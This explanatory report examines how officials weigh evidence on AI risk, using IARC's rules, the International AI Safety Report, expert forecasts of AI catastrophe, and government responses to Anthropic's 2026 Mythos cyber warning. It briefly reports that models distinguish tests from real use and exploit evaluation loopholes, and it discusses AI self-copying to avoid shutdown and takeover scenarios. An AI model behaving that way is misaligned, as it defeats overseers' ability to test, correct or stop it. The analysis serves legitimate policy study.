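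IARC's rule can also exclude recent results that do not come from a company. In 2015, IARC considered the published findings of the Agricultural Health Study but not newer, unpublished ones. The study's next analysis appeared in 2017, 30 months after IARC's decision, and again found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC says nobody should guess how one new study would have changed its experts' opinion.

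### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on advanced AI for policymakers. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report's rule is to bring together existing evidence, state as concretely as possible what that evidence supports, and point out the gaps. It does not recommend policies.

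The reason for this approach is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may adopt measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. An evidence rule as strict as IARC's would make governments more likely to wait too long.

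None of the more than 30 people who wrote the Safety Report lists an AI developer as their affiliation. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

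The writers considered the reviewers' comments but had the final say, so the developers could point out errors but could not block a finding. Barrios and colleagues' experiment on company review rights suggests that readers care about this difference.

Some reviewers were not independent of the writers. SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, two organisations that work on AI risk, each had a staff member among the writers and also reviewed the draft. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, helped run the secretariat. These organisations may have improved the Safety Report, but an official shouldn't count their agreement with it as separate confirmation.

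For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also used new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels. Bengio writes in his foreword that more specific scenarios and forecasts should help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. IARC's groups don't accommodate scenarios and forecasts, because they describe how strong the existing evidence is that something causes cancer.

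### Who stands behind the claim about biological weapons

The Safety Report counts growing concern that AI could help people make biological weapons among the main developments of 2025. As evidence, it cites several companies that released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with developing such weapons.

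Developers provide nearly all the support for this claim. They chose the safeguards, and they usually run or commission the tests before a release. Adding safeguards is some evidence of real concern, because they cost money and can make a product less useful. Anyone can also confirm that a company announced safeguards, without having to trust its test results.

The test result itself is harder to interpret. A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its model performed alarmingly well, or because its tests were too few or too crude to settle the question. Adding safeguards in both cases is careful, but it means an official learns less about the model from the announcement than she would from one based on strong evidence. To decide how much to raise her risk estimate, she would need to see what the company tested and what result would have reassured it.

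The Safety Report also relies on companies for its claim that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It attributes the claim to "security analyses by AI companies", so readers can see its source. Companies can see how people use their models, which few outsiders can do. But they may have reasons to emphasise the attacks they detected, and they can't report the ones they missed.

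Independent testing would reduce the uncertainty about both risks but not remove it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. Officials should therefore be cautious about a reassuring result, even from an external evaluator.

### What each rule costs

Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and nobody else has tested the model. An officer using the Admiralty code might mark this B6, meaning a usually reliable source with a claim nobody can yet judge. IARC's rule would exclude the claim until the company published enough detail for others to review it. The Safety Report could include the claim and explain that only the developer had tested the model.

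Exclusion is the simplest rule, but it discards some evidence that a careful reader would give some weight. The regulator in the earlier example raised her estimate from 0.1% to 0.8% after hearing from a source she suspected of bias. If her agency had barred that source, she would have stayed at 0.1%. The rule may still be worthwhile if it leads companies to publish data they would otherwise keep secret, which would improve everyone's later estimates.

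IARC can also wait longer for evidence than an AI regulator can. It judged glyphosate in 2015 using summaries from 1993 and 2004, and the chemical had not changed in that time. By contrast, the Safety Report says that the length of programming task that AI agents can reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year. Evidence that takes two years to reach the public may describe models that few people still use.

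The EU's experience with pesticides shows what regulators need to use a company's unpublished evidence safely. The law specified which tests companies had to submit, international guidelines set out how to run them, and reviewers read the full reports. They rejected one mouse study because of a probable viral infection, and one rat study partly because its report did not give the purity or batch number of the chemical. A short summary might have omitted both problems. Writers who synthesise existing research on AI depend much more on what developers choose to disclose, although laws that require outside audits could give governments better access.

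Describing a source's limits preserves the most information, but it leaves readers to decide how much weight to give the source. The People Lab's officials paid little attention to how researchers had evaluated a programme when its effect was large, so they might overlook a caveat beside an alarming claim. One minister may take a phrase such as "could not rule out" to mean a 1% chance, and another a 30% chance. Samet's captains could consult the army manual's definitions while assigning probabilities to the grades, and they still disagreed widely.

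## Forecasters: catastrophe probabilities and their use in government

Forecasters give a probability instead of a vague phrase such as "could not rule out". But a minister still needs to know which event the probability refers to, because published forecasts of AI disasters cover events ranging from 50 deaths to human extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, who had built their track records on short-range questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes each group as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

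The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. People within each group also disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. At least a quarter of the experts therefore gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

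### What the 2026 figures measure

The Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts give monthly forecasts about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The ninth round, which also included superforecasters and members of the public, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasters gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

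| Date | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That holds for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

To get a single figure from this table, an official has to decide how likely rapid progress is. According to a summary quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier round gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This range is rough because it combines averages with medians from different rounds, and one reader disputed the summary of the experts' answers.

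The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by that year. Superforecasters thought a disaster of this size was more likely than experts did, although in 2022 they had given extinction a much lower probability than experts had.

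Another set of estimates comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts had to assume that governments and organisations would continue existing practices but add no new AI-specific safeguards. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

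On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. The highest published figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic mitigations," five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

| Source | Outcome | Period and assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
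| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, rapid progress by 2030 | Experts 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030, no new AI-specific safeguards | Experts 21.5% |

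The Delphi figure for five years is about 20 times the panel's 1% for 2030, even though the panel assumed rapid progress. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two define a catastrophe. The panel's threshold, a tenth of the world's population, is more than 800 million people, while a harm in the Delphi study could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The panel's median expert expected Americans to report $50 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress was rapid. Two years of losses at that rate would reach the Delphi study's financial threshold if AI caused all of them.

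The two studies also summarise answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the panel's published figures are medians. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%.

An official also cannot combine the 24 Delphi risks into one by treating them as independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. If they overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no more than that of the largest risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to how often such events happen.

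### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

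Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log odds, the concerned group moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics, and the sceptics moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group. If these shifts are treated as the weight each group gave to the other's estimate, the weights are 0.05 and 0.03. Even these may be too high, because many participants said the project's arguments had not changed their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates instead cited the attention policymakers and the public had given to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

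The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Governments therefore probably cannot expect the two sides to agree by 2030.

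The deeper disagreement was about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that sweeping changes are usually slow, while the concerned participants started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival drove many less intelligent species to extinction. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. An official can't resolve this disagreement by comparing the two groups' credentials.

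The groups' estimates were much closer for longer-term and less extreme outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for 2100 worryingly high. The two sides may therefore be closer on policy than one would expect from their probabilities.

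*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates how little agreement there is with the groups' starting figures, which differ by a factor of 250. But the Institute had picked the participants because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart two randomly chosen specialists would be.

### What a short-range record can show

If experts and superforecasters can't persuade each other, an official might trust whichever group has been more accurate so far. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

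Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

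On each of these four questions, the experts gave the actual result roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflected the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so their combined evidence may be closer in strength to that from a single question.

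The 2026 panel's experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely, so superforecasters who underestimated progress have some reason to raise their risk estimates. But even if they multiplied their 0.38% estimate by five, the result would be 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

People who forecast AI progress accurately may also not be accurate about its dangers. The Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The results do give an official a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's opinion, because taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that assumed current trends would continue, and neither rule is much help in estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

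Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show who is good at estimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that evaluators would need about a hundred million questions with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher.

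Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and luck in which questions they get affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. Testing whether a single forecaster habitually exaggerates rare risks takes fewer still. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and those estimates are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. But even this test requires hundreds of events, and nobody has hundreds of potential AI catastrophes with known outcomes.

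### The prediction market that American analysts ignored

American intelligence agencies had their own forecasts for a decade but barely used them. In 2010 they launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, where staff traded shares in future events using points instead of money. If a share paid one point when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, a price of 0.6 points implied a 60% chance of a test.

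About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on a prediction market for intelligence agencies. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) write in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one person they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. The agency that built the market couldn't find another agency willing to run it permanently, and the market's funding ended in 2020. Intelligence agencies also paid for the forecasting competition won by the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the project's forecasts in a finished report.

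Samotin and colleagues spoke to 25 national security professionals who knew these projects, including regional analysts, ambassadors and a National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers by the barrier each person described.

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | No office was responsible, and analysts had no career incentive to cite forecasts |
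| Lack of interest | 14 | Decision makers didn't know what to do with a percentage |
| Doubts about usefulness | 12 | Few people knew how accurate the forecasts had been |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | Busy analysts had no time for a new tool |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

Some analysts may have seen the market as a threat because it gave junior and senior staff an equal voice and recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee had assumed it was a pastime for colleagues who "did not have an actual job". Another complained that its designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", and a third said few major foreign policy decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

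AI forecasts can also leave the useful question unanswered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this, because the models were already public. An official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene would probably have counted it.

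Most of these barriers would have existed no matter who produced the forecasts. Only one of the answers that Samotin and colleagues describe was mainly about the source. That interviewee said analysts might dismiss the forecasts unless they came from an office trusted throughout government. The market's greater weakness was that no rule required analysts to consult it. Fifteen interviewees would have required analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would then treat the forecasts as a formality. Many interviewees also thought that one sufficiently senior supporter could have made analysts use the forecasts by asking to see them.

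The interviews probably understate the importance of transparency. Samotin and colleagues identified the barriers by asking how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, a question that invites answers about budgets and responsibilities. When they asked what information should accompany a forecast, most interviewees wanted to know how the platform worked, and several asked who had taken part or what evidence lay behind the number. An estimate also had a more lasting effect on Nakajima's education officials when they read how researchers had reached it.

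The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people mainly through earlier forecasting projects and their own academic contacts. The participants also gave their own explanations for why the market had failed, and these may be wrong. For example, an overconfident analyst is unlikely to cite her own overconfidence as a barrier.

### Officials who have cited AI forecasts

Senior officials have publicly discussed AI forecasts, but it is much harder to find a decision that a forecast changed. The most prominent case involves *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans within about three years. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, US Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether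 the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance had therefore thought about the problem, but his answer depended on competition with China rather than on how likely the scenario was. An official can believe a forecast and still reject the policy its authors prefer. *AI 2027* is also a story, so its appeal to a busy politician is weak evidence of how he would respond to a table of probabilities.

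Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report the remark, would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. One official could demand emergency measures at 15% while another felt reassured, so it is difficult to infer anything about policy from the number an official quotes.

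A document would be better evidence of influence if it stated which forecast officials had used and what they would have done had the forecast been lower. Forecasters also advise governments in private, so such documents may exist but be secret. Public examples therefore probably understate how often forecasts affect decisions.

The British government, like the American one, ran an internal forecasting market and later closed it. It has also used scenarios to plan for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out five possible futures, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. A department's officials can test a plan against each of them without agreeing on which is most likely, but they can't work out from the scenarios alone how much to spend on preparing for the worst one.

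### Whether governments should use the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, they say, and "a forecaster told us 10%" is not one. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify the number:

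- Past events can show how often something happens, which is how insurers estimate the risk of a car accident. But nothing that has happened so far closely resembles extinction caused by AI.
- A reliable theory can replace direct experience. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size rises. No comparable theory covers AI and society's response to it.
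- Judgment is all that remains, and the judgments of well-informed people differ by factors of a hundred or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would soon expose a biased election forecaster, but nothing comparable corrects these biases. They mention reasons why forecasters may also err in the other direction, but find them less persuasive.

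One reply is that an unreliable estimate still deserves a little weight. Suppose that the regulator who puts the odds at 1 to 1,000 hears the AI experts' 3%. She is unsure of her own estimate by a factor of ten, and she thinks that the experts' random error is a factor of about 30 and that their bias could be a factor of ten in either direction. The formula gives the experts' estimate a weight of 0.24, so her own estimate more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.22%, but remains far below 3%.

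This reply does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because they are concerned with what a government can justify to its citizens as well as what an official should believe. The regulator may be right to double her estimate and still be unable to use it to justify a ban to a company that would lose its business.

A reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates, while people who oppose such limits do not. Much of the dispute is therefore about who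 bears the burden of proof when the evidence is poor.

A government's decision on a policy also implies a probability, even if the government refuses to state one. Suppose that a policy costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The policy is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower. The AI experts' estimate of 3% would justify the policy, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If the policy cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1% and either estimate would justify it, so the choice of source would not affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor demand the strongest justification for expensive policies, which are the ones where this choice matters in the example.

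The same arithmetic weakens one of their arguments that forecasts are inflated. They say a common scoring rule heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. In another footnote they give the more exact result that she should report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. A forecaster who considers 0.01% and 2% equally likely to be right should say about 1%. That is higher than many people would expect, but it is the right figure for comparing the policy's cost with its expected benefit.

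Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on useful tasks or its effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a record on them. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the Institute's expert panel. But the tournament's forecasters did poorly on several AI milestones, so a forecaster's record may show that she has little skill.

### Asking for more than one number

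Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that a single probability hides too much. In a brief published in May 2026, he proposes asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. He would count whatever neither body of evidence covers as ignorance.

He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Her *belief* in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6, because she knows that one of the six sides has a star. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If she had to give a probability, she might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen.

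An expert could report her view of an AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn converts these into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

An estimate of 25% could then come from an expert who thinks she has all the evidence she needs (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from one who knows almost nothing (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which, even though the first expert's estimate is a reason to act and the second's is mostly a reason to fund research.

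Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. If C is 0.0005 for both, the sceptics' 0.1% could come from (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's 25% from (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for these numbers. Lohn thinks their values of C probably did differ, based on the reasons they gave.

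The example also depends heavily on his formula, which leaves out ignorance. Another common rule splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Under that rule, the sceptics' probability would be 25% and the concerned group's about 50%. The difference between the groups would shrink from a factor of 250 to a factor of two, even though neither group had learned anything new.

Combining experts' views is no easier. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they reached their views independently. If the rest of each view is ignorance, both add evidence for catastrophe, and their combined belief in it is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, they mostly agree on safety, and their combined belief in catastrophe is only about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such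 different results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at giving these numbers than probabilities, which they have practised more.

Lohn's two questions are useful even without the mathematics, because an expert who answers them reveals how much of her estimate rests on evidence. But they also give advocates more numbers to choose from. In his example, a campaigner could truthfully say that the concerned group considers catastrophe 99.85% plausible, and a developer could truthfully say that the same group's belief in it is only 0.05%. Officials who hear one of these figures without the others would depend even more on the person who chose it.

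## Developers: the warnings of 2026 and how governments answered

American intelligence analysts ignored an accurate prediction market for ten years, but American officials acted quickly on an AI developer's warning in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of what hackers could do with it. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks about the model the same day. But when developers called in September for the whole industry to slow down, President Trump refused.

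### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine.

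Outsiders could check these three examples because the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once the document is published, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it by April, but until then they can't tell whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic also predicted that such abilities would soon spread to less careful people and that the consequences "could be severe", but a list of flaws could not prove that forecast.

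Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

### Washington acts on the company's word

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called a meeting with bank CEOs at short notice. Those invited included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many were already in Washington for an industry event, which made the meeting easier to arrange.

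No outside test of Mythos was public at that point. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis of the meeting, says that Anthropic based its decision to withhold the model on internal testing. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with American officials before the announcement, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The officials may have seen evidence that the public had not. But three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", so the officials had apparently not finished their own assessment.

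At the time, Anthropic was fighting in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Cryptonew, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the Treasury itself had moved on 2 March to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials may still believe what a company tells them about its own model, even if they distrust the company in another respect.

However, officials could have called the meeting without fully believing Anthropic's announcement. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that any current model could seriously threaten banks, and takes the announcement to imply 90%. If warning the banks takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at 10%, she needs to give the announcement a weight of only about 0.1 to justify calling them in.

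Other central banks soon followed. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported similar plans in Britain. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, gave a hedged warning in New York and named Anthropic as his source. He said the company "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

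### The British government's own test

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos. It has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems, which most governments could not do. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

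Mythos finished in three of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. This is also weak evidence that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6, which finished in none of its ten. If the two models were equally good and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses every attempt.

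The simulation was also easier than a real attack. The researchers gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to them, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems.

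These results supported part of Anthropic's claim by confirming that the model was unusually good at attacking computers. But the tests didn't examine whether it had found thousands of flaws in real software or whether it could get into a bank.

### What officials cited once the test existed

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) mentioned Anthropic's announcement but relied on the Institute for the claim that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested. They also cited the Institute's assessment that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year instead of a nearly threefold one. They didn't explain exactly what was doubling, and they left out the Institute's caveats about undefended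 networks.

Ministers had more than one reason to cite the Institute. It is independent of Anthropic, so citing it made the warning more credible. It also belongs to Kendall's own department, and the letter praises it as the most advanced body of its kind in any government, so citing it let her take some credit for the Institute.

Six days later Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same evaluation but described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models. Neither letter's word for the change comes from the Institute's published evaluation, which found "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, so each official could find some support for her wording. A company that received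 both letters would have read two descriptions of the same evaluation's findings, one calling the change substantial and the other incremental.

Euro-area officials had less evidence. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported in mid-April that supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were still gathering information. In Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said only that Mythos "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting flaws in financial institutions' software. By 13 May, the ECB's Frank Elderson was more certain. In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), he called Mythos "a game-changer" and listed three ways in which it surpassed existing tools, but he named no test. Euro-area banks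 had no access to the model, so they could not check for themselves.

British banks had the same problem, and judged themselves ready for Mythos without having been able to try it. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group convened by the Bank of England declared the industry "prepared" on 22 April. More than five weeks later, Bailey said British banks still could not use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

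The more formal responses came later and hardly mentioned Anthropic. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement that named no developer or model and introduced no new requirements. In July the ECB asked the large banks it supervises for detailed action plans by 31 October. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) based the request on the EU's existing law on digital resilience and referred banks to public cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. She described the danger as a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool".

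Two days later Bailey wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee in much more measured terms than he had used in New York. Bailey (2026) cited the Institute's evaluation of OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, as evidence that Mythos was no longer unique. He wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, and he warned that success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets.

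| Date in 2026 | Official or body | Response | Source named for the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve chair | Urgent meeting with bank chiefs | None on the record, though the meeting was about Anthropic's model |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada | Meeting with banks | None reported |
| 14 April | Bank of England governor | Urged regulators to understand the model quickly | Anthropic |
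| 15 April | British technology and security ministers | Open letter to businesses | UK AI Security Institute |
| 21 April | President of Germany's central bank | Called on authorities to prevent misuse | None reported |
| 21 April | Ofcom | Letter to operators of essential services | UK AI Security Institute |
| 13 May | ECB's supervisory vice-chair | Told banks to fix flaws faster | None |
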